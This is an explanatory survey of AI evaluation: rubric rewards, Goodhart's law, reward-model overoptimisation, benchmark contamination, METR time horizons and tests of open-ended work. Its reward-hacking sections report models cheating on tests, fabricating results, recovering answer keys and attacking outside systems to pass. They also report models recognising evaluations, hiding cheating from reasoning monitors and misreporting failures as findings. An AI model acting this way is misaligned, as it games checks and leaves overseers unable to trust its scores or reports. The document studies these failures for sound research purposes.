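5. GRPO, the algorithm that also trains models on code and mathematics, reinforces the answers that scored above their group's average.

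In the simplest version, the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j},$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. With one criterion of each kind, an answer that misses only the optional one gets 2.6/2.9, or 0.90. A rubric with a single criterion, "the final answer is correct", gives the same reward as an ordinary answer key. Developers can also combine the two. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), one group trained a model with checkers on closed problems and rubrics on open questions, and the mixture worked better than either alone.

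In Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, the best method was to show the judge the whole rubric and ask for one overall mark. Models trained this way scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than models trained on marks given without a rubric. But GPT-4o-mini supplied the training rewards and also graded the final test, so part of the gain could reflect that judge's preferences. The method also brought a smaller relative gain of 7% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. This is stronger evidence of improvement because the test is graded against an answer key.

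In a separate comparison, having a good reference answer mattered more than having a human write the rubric. Rubrics written by a model with a reference answer led to a HealthBench score of 35.9%, compared with 34.8% for physicians' rubrics and 32.0% for rubrics written by a model without a reference. But automatic rubrics are not interchangeable with human ones. In *Rubricon* (2026), the best automatic method had an average correlation of only 0.428 with human rubrics across four benchmarks.

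In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) extracted research goals and ten-item rubrics from published papers, then trained a model to write research plans. A frozen copy of the same model graded the plans using the rubrics. Rubrics favor longer plans, which have more chances to cover each item, so any plan over 750 words lost points. To judge the results, twenty-five machine learning experts spent 225 hours comparing plans the model wrote for 100 goals before training with those it wrote after.

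The experts preferred the trained model's plans 70% of the time, and the average mark rose from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10. However, they preferred its plans only 44% of the time for clarity and 36% for feasibility. The model had learned to cover more requirements by proposing more complicated work. Nobody carried out the plans, so the experts' verdicts are predictions. A jury of three leading models had a corrected agreement of only 0.30 with the experts. The grades became less trustworthy as training went on, an early sign of overoptimisation, so the researchers used a version of the model from before that decline.

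Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model on medical questions with a strong judge, then asked three leading models to compare its answers with those from before training. When given the rubric, these models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions, but without it they preferred the original answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

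The rubrics may explain this result. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for including something, and less than 9% depended on whether its claims were true or on what it left out. Listing the facts that a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way an answer could mislead or ramble. The answers also grew much longer during training, which the word limit prevented in the research-plan experiment. The evidence is limited because the judges were all models, and physicians might have disagreed with them in either comparison. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained only once in each setting.

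A second problem is that weaker judges can give answers credit for criteria they don't meet. When GPT-4o-mini provided the training rewards for medical answers, the three leading models unanimously rejected 39% of the newly credited criteria early in training and 65% by the end. A typical mistake was to give credit for a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part.

The method in *RAR^2* tackles inconsistent judges by grading every answer several times. If $\varphi$ is the correlation between two gradings of the same answer, the reliability of an average of $K$ gradings is

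$$\rho_K = \frac{K\varphi}{1 + (K-1)\varphi}.$$

With five gradings, a criterion with $\varphi = 0.2$ has a reliability of 0.56, while one with $\varphi = 0.05$ has a reliability of 0.21. The method drops criteria whose reliability is unlikely to reach 0.5, except those that matter for other reasons, and trains on the rest. Compared with ordinary rubric training, this raised average test scores by 3.1 points for a small model and 3.7 for a larger one. Steadier rewards therefore seem to improve rubric training. But the test scores also come from rubrics, and even a perfectly stable criterion can reward the wrong thing, so the gains don't establish that people would prefer the answers.

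### When experts disagree

Better graders can't remove disagreement among the experts they are meant to imitate. When two physicians give opposite verdicts, any verdict contradicts one of them. The physicians agree in 77.5% of the HealthBench cases. Even a perfect grader would match a randomly chosen physician in all of those cases but only half of the rest, or at most about 89% of the time.

Replacing a few harsh or lenient graders would hardly reduce disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences in physicians' overall strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, while the choice of criterion explained 15.8%. The other 81.8% depended on the particular case. Removing the votes of seven unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points.

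Missing information explains some of the disagreement between physicians. They disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation was vague or left out something important, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. They disagreed in only 13.4% of cases where the medicine itself was ambiguous, perhaps because they could agree that a good answer should admit the uncertainty. If fuller conversations reduced disagreement in the vague cases to the level of the others, disagreement in this sample would fall from about 19% to about 13%. That would be worthwhile, but it would leave a good deal of disagreement about cases that seem clear.

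Part of the remaining disagreement is probably due to individual experts being inconsistent. In an earlier study of breast biopsies, pathologists who looked again at a borderline sample repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. Averaging more verdicts reduces this kind of noise, but it doesn't settle a real difference of opinion, such as whether a worried patient needs a brief answer or a thorough one. If physicians are evenly split, asking a thousand of them only measures the split more precisely. Nobody knows how much of the disagreement on HealthBench comes from each source, because no physician graded the same case twice.

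Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that benchmarks keep the full spread of verdicts, so that users can distinguish an answer that experts reject from one they disagree about. This works well for measurement, but a training run or a search still needs a single number, so its designer has to decide whose opinions count and by how much.

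## What happens to a score when systems are trained to raise it?

A score can match expert opinion closely at the start of a training run and poorly by the end. Training reinforces any behaviour that raises the score, including behaviour that is scored too highly. This is an example of Goodhart's law, often stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart originally observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once someone relies on them for control.

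### Four forms of Goodhart's law

In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four forms of the law, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes. In the regressional form, the proxy is right on average but contains errors. A basketball club that picks players by height alone will get some good ones, but the tallest applicant usually isn't the best, because height is only part of what makes a good player. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for this. If quality and error are independent, normally distributed and zero on average, then

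$$\text{expected quality} = \text{score} \times \frac{\text{Var(quality)}}{\text{Var(quality)} + \text{Var(error)}},$$

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If the errors vary as much as the quality does, an answer that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2, and one that scores 6 has an expected quality of 3. The score exaggerates the improvement, but a higher score still means a better answer on average.

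In the extremal form, a pattern that holds in ordinary cases fails to hold in extreme ones. Suppose a model judge learned from answers of up to a page, and the longer ones were better. It may then give a ten-page answer a very high score, even though readers don't want one that long.

In the causal form, the proxy and the goal are correlated only because something else affects both. People who know a subject well tend to write longer answers about it, but padding an answer doesn't add knowledge.

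In the adversarial form, an agent deliberately games the score. For example, a model might add a note to its answer telling the judge to give it full marks.

Errors do much more damage if a few are huge. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that normally distributed errors cause only a weak version of the problem. If huge errors are more common than huge differences in real quality, higher scores can go with lower quality among the top scorers. Suppose a grader is usually accurate to within a point, but a bug gives 100 extra points to one answer in 10,000. If we pick the highest-scoring of 10 answers, there is only a 0.1% chance that any of them triggered the bug, so the pick is almost certainly a good one. Among 100,000 answers, though, the top scorer is almost certainly one that triggered it.

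### How far can a search push a learned judge?

Measuring this with human judges would take an enormous number of verdicts. Gao and colleagues instead used a large reward model, which predicts which of two answers people would prefer, as the standard of true quality. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models to imitate it using most of those labels. They then used best-of-$n$ selection, in which a language model writes $n$ answers to a question and a small reward model picks the one it scores highest. The large reward model then scored the chosen answer.

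The amount of optimisation is $d$, the square root of the divergence between the starting model's answers and the selected ones. For best-of-$n$ selection,

$$d = \sqrt{\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}}, \qquad \text{true quality} = d(\alpha - \beta d).$$

The scale sets the starting model's average quality at zero. $\alpha$ determines how quickly quality rises at first, and $\beta$ how strongly the judge's mistakes pull it back down. Both depend on the judge. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the formula gives these values:

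| Answers to choose from | d | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

Quality peaks at about 150 answers. With 24 million to choose from, the answer the judge scores highest is no better than one picked at random. The experiment stopped at 60,000 answers, so the last row is extrapolated from the formula. Gao and colleagues chose that formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

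Regressional errors alone would not make quality fall, so the paper attributes most of the decline to the extremal form. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, with $\ln d$ in place of the second $d$ in the formula. Larger judges and more training data both reduced the damage. A penalty for moving away from the starting model, like the one in GRPO, only had the same effect as stopping training early, although this result may depend on the training settings. The experiment's main weakness is that it used a model as its standard of true quality, so it leaves out any mismatch between that model and people's judgments.

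Some methods train a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate judge. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods overoptimise too, and that the reinforcement learning formula fits their results well. Correcting for answer length didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. In a simplified setting, they proved that the gain in quality grows roughly in proportion to

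$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\ K)},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons the judge learned from and $K$ is the limit on the divergence, $d^2$. Experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, again labelled by a model, fitted this closely. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles $\ln M$, so it raises the highest achievable gain by only about 40%. A developer who optimises further than the data support gains nothing and risks making the answers worse.

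### Cheating by current models

Gao and colleagues did not expect to see the adversarial form in 2022 because their models were too weak for it, but current models are strong enough. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system raises its score without doing what the score was meant to reward.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a person would need for the software tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. Its time horizon is 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and over 270 hours if it counts as success. Leaving those attempts out gives 71 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. In its own report on the model, quoted by R&D World,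 OpenAI acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results".

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) collects other cases for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligent AI. In one, the software company Cursor had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-Bench Pro. The reviewing model classified 63% of the successful attempts as ones where Claude had found a known solution instead of working one out. Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 tried to recover a benchmark's answer key in 18 runs and succeeded in two of them. In the most serious case, in July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked outside companies' systems, apparently to cheat on their assigned tests.

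*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% of the time without cheating. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's newest models had the lowest rates, and *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026) gives the rates for several others.

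| Measured by | What the rate describes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| METR, early 2026 | Attempts by Claude Opus 4.6 on early tasks from one benchmark, MirrorCode | About 80% |
| Cursor, June 2026 | Successes of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro | 63% |
| Kouremetis, July 2026 | All passes by 22 models on cybersecurity tasks | 37.1% |
| Gray Swan, late 2026 | Runs by GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Gray Swan, late 2026 | Runs by Claude Fable 5.2 and by Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
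| Gray Swan, late 2026 | Runs by Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Gray Swan, late 2026 | Runs by Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The rates from different evaluators aren't comparable, because the tasks differ and some rates are shares of all attempts while others are shares of successes. But Gray Swan's figures for recent models on the same scenarios vary widely.

A low cheating rate may also mean that a model recognises tests. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured how often Claude models took a forbidden shortcut in one environment. Adding a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's rate from 34% to 7%, but cut the older Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a few days and calls it very tentative. But it supports METR's warning that a sharp fall in cheating by future models might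 mean they had learned to evade detection. METR found it partly reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated openly, since that suggested OpenAI could detect misbehaviour.

Models seem much more likely to try to cheat on hard problems. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave models unseen coding problems in an environment that couldn't leak the answers. Nearly every model still tried to recover the answers, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui argues that the models learned this in training environments that did leak answers. That is plausible, because training reinforces any attempt that passes, but these tests don't show where the behavior came from.

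It is less clear whether more capable models cheat more. Rogero cites two comparisons in which they generally cheated more, though each had one company's models as an exception, and a third in which they cheated less. A more capable model can find more ways to cheat but is also better able to solve any given task without cheating, so the answer could depend on how hard the tasks are.

Cheating also spreads between agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. The effect carried over to a new problem, where 70%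 of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

This is a particular problem for evolutionary search, because the model may copy a cheat from one high-scoring program into many others.

### How benchmarks wear out

A benchmark score can become misleading even if no model cheats during the test. One cause is contamination, where test questions or their answers get into a model's training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes using GPT-5 to probe three models from different companies for knowledge of the benchmark's tasks. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem description.

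OpenAI had first noticed the problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that seemed almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a setting called "edit_only", which the task description didn't ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled which version of the software had introduced the setting.

The same audit examined 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because an earlier model had often failed them. At least 59.4% of these, or about 82 problems, had serious flaws, and many of their tests rejected correct solutions. If no model could legitimately pass those 82, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%. The leading score had reached 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier, so broken tasks may have accounted for most of the remaining 19.1 points. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

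Another cause is saturation, when scores get so close to the maximum that they no longer distinguish the best models. MMLU took about three years to saturate. Humanity's Last Exam, a harder successor, came out in early 2025, when the best model scored 13.4%. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the best score had reached 44.7% by April 2026.

METR's time horizon saturates differently, with estimates becoming extremely uncertain once a model can do the hardest tasks. In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The longest tasks in the set took people about 30 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might move the estimate to 8 or 20 hours.

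Developers can also make a benchmark less informative by choosing what to train for. In *How to game the METR plot*, shash42 (2025) pointed out that METR's data included only 14 tasks that took people between one and four hours, the range in which the leading models of 2025 fell. The topics of those tasks were public. If training on similar topics helped a model pass three more of the 14, its success rate in that range would rise by 21 percentage points. A company might do this unintentionally, because it could have other reasons to train on those topics. The model would be better at those tasks, but people would read the higher number as evidence about software work in general.

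### Which remedies work?

Keeping tests secret is the most direct protection against contamination. Gray Swan keeps its questions private, and OpenAI plans to invest in more privately written benchmarks. But secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to find faulty questions, like the ones in SWE-bench Verified. It also does little to stop a model from looking for the answers during the test, as Gui's unseen problems show.

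Replacing old questions with new ones helps with contamination and saturation, but it gets more expensive as models improve. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee estimates that timing one person on a single 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Fifty such tasks would cost at least $400,000, even with one person per task. Scores on new questions also can't be compared with older models' scores unless someone tests those models again.

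Using several graders can catch cheating that one would miss. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tested three ways to detect cheating on programming problems: extra hidden tests, a model judge, and a check for changes to the test files. The model judge was highly effective in clear cases, and the hidden tests added very little. But a model trained on the combined verdict of several graders will tend to find whatever they all accept, so it is useful to keep one grader out of training and use it only for checking. The judges that didn't see the rubric served this purpose in the rubric experiment on medical questions.

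Developers can also limit optimisation, or retrain the judge as the model changes. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit of dividing training into $k$ rounds and retraining the judge on new labels for each round. In their formula for reinforcement learning, this adds $\beta d \ln k$ to the final quality. With the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$ as before and $d = 2$, four rounds would raise quality from 1.65 to 2.35. This assumes that each retrained judge is as reliable as the first was at the start, which they did not test.

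Telling models not to cheat has mixed results. Rogero reproduces a 2025 METR result in which adding "Please do not cheat" left the cheating rate on one task at 80%. In 2026, Kouremetis found a much larger effect from strict instructions with explicit penalties, which cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight of the 22 models still passed some tasks by cheating, and instructions made four models cheat more.

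Rogero also describes inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that exploiting the score is allowed. Anthropic found that models that learned to reward hack also became more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. Giving permission seems to weaken that link, perhaps because the model no longer learns to break instructions. The method may protect the model's other behaviour, but it doesn't make the score more accurate.

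Penalising a model for writing about cheating in its reasoning is riskier, because it can train the model to keep cheating without writing about it. This removes one of the best ways to detect the problem.

### Why exact checkers hold up better

If the goal is a correct proof of a given formal statement, a proof assistant largely avoids the first three forms of Goodhart's law. It makes no random errors for a search to exploit. It applies the same rules to a bizarre proof as to an ordinary one. It also doesn't accept proofs because of features, such as length, that merely tend to go with correctness. The adversarial form remains, because a search can find a bug in the kernel, as happened with the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. Developers can fix such a bug within days, but nobody can list all the ways a judge of essays might go wrong.

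A score can be bad even when every quantity in it is measured exactly. Google Cloud warns AlphaEvolve's users that a quantity with no upper limit can outweigh one that runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the score is a program's accuracy, from 0 to 1, plus the number of requests it handles per second. Losing all accuracy would lower the score by at most one point, and handling two more requests per second would more than make up for that. Google Cloud recommends dividing each quantity by its starting value before combining them, so that they begin on the same scale.

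Test suites are easier to cheat than proof assistants, and much of the measured cheating involved them. A score can also mislead when the checker's verdict is correct. When Claude copied a known fix in Cursor's audit, the fix may have worked, and a user who only wanted working code might be satisfied, but a copied fix gives very little evidence of whether the model could repair a fault that nobody has repaired before. Rewarding copying in training also teaches the model to look for existing answers.

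Unsolved problems avoid this weakness because there is no answer to copy. A checked proof of a long-standing conjecture is therefore good evidence that the system, with whatever human help it had, can do new mathematics. Several models can attempt the same problem at the same time, but once it is solved, the solution may appear in later models' training data, so the problem can't be reused. The difficulty of an unsolved problem is also hard to know in advance, so a model's failure to solve one is weak evidence of its limits. For open-ended work, new problems are plentiful, but someone still has to judge the results.

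## Do gains on verifiable tasks carry over to open-ended work?

Models can be worse at open-ended work than at code and mathematics, yet improve at it just as fast or faster. People often confuse being worse at something with improving at it more slowly. Suppose a model's pass rate on a set of coding tasks rises from 70% to 90% in a year, while the share of its reports that clients accept rises from 10% to 40%. The model is still much worse at writing reports, but its score for them rose by 30 points, compared with 20 for code.

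Even that comparison is shaky, because points on different tests aren't equal units. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, finds this problem in every measure of AI capability. A delay in years is easier to interpret. Suppose models match professionals at routine programming in 2025 and at routine report writing in 2027. If they match professionals at harder programming in 2026 and at harder reports in 2028, the delay is still two years, so report writing is behind but not improving more slowly. If they don't match professionals at harder reports until 2031, the delay has grown to five years, so report writing is also improving more slowly. Somebody still has to decide which reports are as hard as which programs, but professionals' performance gives a rough reference point.

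### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon expresses what a model can do in hours of human work. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) gives a short account of the method. People with suitable expertise complete a set of software and reasoning tasks, and METR records how long they take. Models attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

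$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}.$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs for the task, $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon, and $\beta$ determines how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the exponent is zero and the predicted success rate is 50%. For a model with a horizon of eight hours and $\beta = 0.7$, the curve gives these values:

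| Time a person needs | 30 minutes | 2 hours | 8 hours | 32 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted success rate | 94% | 80% | 50% | 20% |

This model's 80% time horizon is two hours, a quarter of its 50% horizon. The 80% figure is more useful for deciding what work to delegate, because the model fails about half of the tasks at its 50% horizon.

A model with an eight-hour horizon may finish in minutes rather than work for eight hours. It also can't necessarily replace a person for a day, because most jobs include tasks unlike METR's. METR pointed this out in 2025, when models already did well on its shorter tasks but could not reliably handle the work of a remote executive assistant.

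The measured pace of progress depends partly on which tasks METR includes. METR originally found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228. The horizon's doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on the old set and 131 days on the enlarged one. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

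### What critics make of it

*Time Horizon 1.1* has 31 tasks that should take a person at least eight hours, but METR timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with this uncertainty included. An error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting the attempts in which people failed would raise them by 28–47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If all the human times are twice as long as they should be, every horizon doubles too, and the growth rate stays the same. METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which might change the growth rate, but ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias.

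A tenfold increase in the horizon also doesn't always represent the same improvement. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, replaced METR's straight-line assumption with a flexible curve and fitted it to 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks, but above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. METR's figures put GPT-4 at about 4 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about an hour, so some of the growth between them was probably in the range where longer tasks are barely harder.

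A result can also depend on a small number of tasks. According to shash42, METR's original data had only six tasks in the range from two to four hours, and most came from cybersecurity contests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed all of them. shash42 suspects it failed because Anthropic was cautious about teaching cybersecurity skills. If so, the failures are weak evidence about longer tasks in general.

The main difficulty is that METR's original tasks are unlike open-ended work. They are well defined, and a newcomer can do them without knowing a particular company's code. In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) adds that developers can turn anything a program can grade into a training environment. To avoid overstating real-world performance, METR's gradable tasks would have to be more realistic than the ones AI companies train on, which METR says is hard to achieve.

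### METR's November 2026 update

METR published updated measurements on 20 November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) focus on abilities that could speed up AI research, and warn in the rest of the title that these "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, and some more open-ended ones.

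The time horizon has kept growing. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length has been doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. This isn't clear evidence of a further speed-up, because the January tasks had already given doubling times of 4.3 months since 2023 and 2.9 months since 2024.

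It is still faster than many people expected. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year and gave about a 20% chance of more than 40 hours. By March, when Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of roughly 12 hours, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecast was much too conservative. A horizon of a 40-hour working week by November is at the upper end of Cotra's original range.

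Models did much worse on the tasks that required judgement. In one, they designed new evaluations of AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that this was unsurprising, and welcomed the move to more creative tests.

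These results are good evidence that models are worse at this kind of work, but weak evidence about how fast they are improving. If staff reject every design, the result is the same whether the designs are hopeless or nearly good.

### Freelance projects and Epoch AI's own work

AI agents have improved very rapidly on the Remote Labor Index, which tests them on work that people have to judge. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), using 240 paid freelance projects from 23 fields. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and succeeds if evaluators judge its result at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both succeeded on about 21%.

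This is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI improves only where a program can check the answers. But some of the early failures had little to do with judgement. In 2025, evaluators found that 45.6% of the failed projects were of poor quality and 35.7% were incomplete. A model can learn to deliver every file a client asked for without developing better taste, although a complete project must still meet a professional standard to count as a success. Freelance clients have also already decided what they want by the time they write a brief, and deciding that is often the most open-ended part of a job.

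Epoch AI tested models on its own work, which comes with fewer instructions. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks such as designing a graphic and planning a research project, on which the models had to meet the standard Epoch AI expects of its staff. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the criteria on average, but Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back their work on every task. The 65% figure also does not mean that automation is 65% complete, because the models may have met the easier criteria first.

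The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that called for judgement. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it set the limit on the tested models' output length so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but produced a chart too crowded to read easily. By contrast, it usually got basic charts right the first time, so Epoch AI had dropped that task from the test, and staff now partly automate it.

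In the November round, Hong found that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% when graded by hand and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more, although the two are roughly tied on Epoch AI's capability index. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, so self-review would not have solved the problem.

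If the two rounds are comparable, OpenAI's newest model gained about five points on the index in the autumn and none on the test of Epoch AI's work, while Anthropic's gained ten points on the index and 17 on the test. So a rise in the index doesn't bring a fixed improvement at open-ended tasks. This fits the view that the abilities are partly separate and that companies pay to improve each one. But the test covers only five categories of work at one organisation, and its graders knew what that organisation likes, so another employer might rank the two models differently.

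### Tests of taste and judgement

TasteVal is an attempt to score research taste, the ability to choose good experiments, although this sounds like something no program can score. It gives a model a goal with a measurable result, such as fine-tuning another model for a particular job. The model designs experiments and draws conclusions, while the same coding agent runs the experiments for every participant. Participants show better taste if they reach a given result with less computing.

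*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) measured research taste by efficiency on eight tasks, comparing Claude Opus 5.5 with 24 recruited experts. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt on each task, and models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

The same generation of models could not design an evaluation that METR's staff found useful. In TasteVal, the goal is a number set in advance, so a model can learn from each experiment whether it is getting closer. Someone designing an evaluation has to work out what is worth measuring and whether a test would measure it, and no experiment answers these questions quickly. TasteVal therefore shows that a task can require a lot of judgement and still have a verifiable result, but it doesn't test whether a model can choose a good research question.

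LMCA, a benchmark from the non-profit Redwood Research, contains more than a thousand conceptual arguments about decision theory, philosophy and AI safety, which are even harder to check. Models score each argument, and the benchmark compares their scores with those of experts. Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, reports steady improvement over the past three years, and calculates that models would match human experts in the first half of 2028 if the trend since 2023 continued. Models have improved similarly in another Redwood test, in which people grade their comments on research notes about AI alignment.

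LMCA is good evidence that models are learning to recognise what experts consider a strong argument. But recognising a strong argument is easier than coming up with one. The experts' recorded scores also work much like an answer key, so a developer could train models on similar data. And because LMCA measures agreement with experts, a model that correctly rejected an argument the experts liked would lose marks.

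### Naam's case that the famous charts mislead

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do at work because evaluators who need to score tasks mechanically end up choosing clear-cut ones, even within computer science. To show the effect, Naam compares forecasts of the 80% time horizon with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. OpenAI's data come from a post on research acceleration, and Google's from its published description of Gemini 4 Argon.

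Some forecasters, including Todd, convert models' scores on Epoch AI's capability index into METR time horizons. Naam finds that the converted horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model available on 1 September 2026, the conversion gives 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon of roughly 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of roughly 9 minutes. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years, overshoots the internal horizons by factors of 111 and 114. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either forecast implies.

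The ratio for OpenAI is 133 when the best model from any company is compared with OpenAI's own data, but it falls to 33 when only OpenAI's models are counted. Naam considers whether Anthropic may be far ahead, but nobody outside the company can check because Anthropic hasn't published comparable data.

Much of the remaining gap could come from how people measure human time, since an engineer who knows a program well can fix it much faster than a newcomer can. In a small comparison in METR's original 2025 study, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's own maintainers to resolve the same issues. METR's horizons mostly use the times of people new to the task. If the companies' figures use the times of their own staff, a difference of that size would reduce Naam's factor of 33 to between about 2 and 7.

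Impossible tasks could explain some of the rest, an objection Naam also lists. Suppose 15% of the requests inside a company can't be fulfilled, perhaps because they leave out something essential. To succeed on 80% of all requests, a model then has to succeed on 94% of the possible ones. For the model in the earlier table, this cuts the 80% horizon from two hours to 30 minutes, although the model is no less capable.

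In Naam's defense, vague and impossible requests are part of real work, and they matter to a manager deciding whom to hire. These objections also explain only why the internal horizon is short, and Naam says it grows slowly too. A constant factor, whether from familiarity or impossible tasks, would not change its growth rate.

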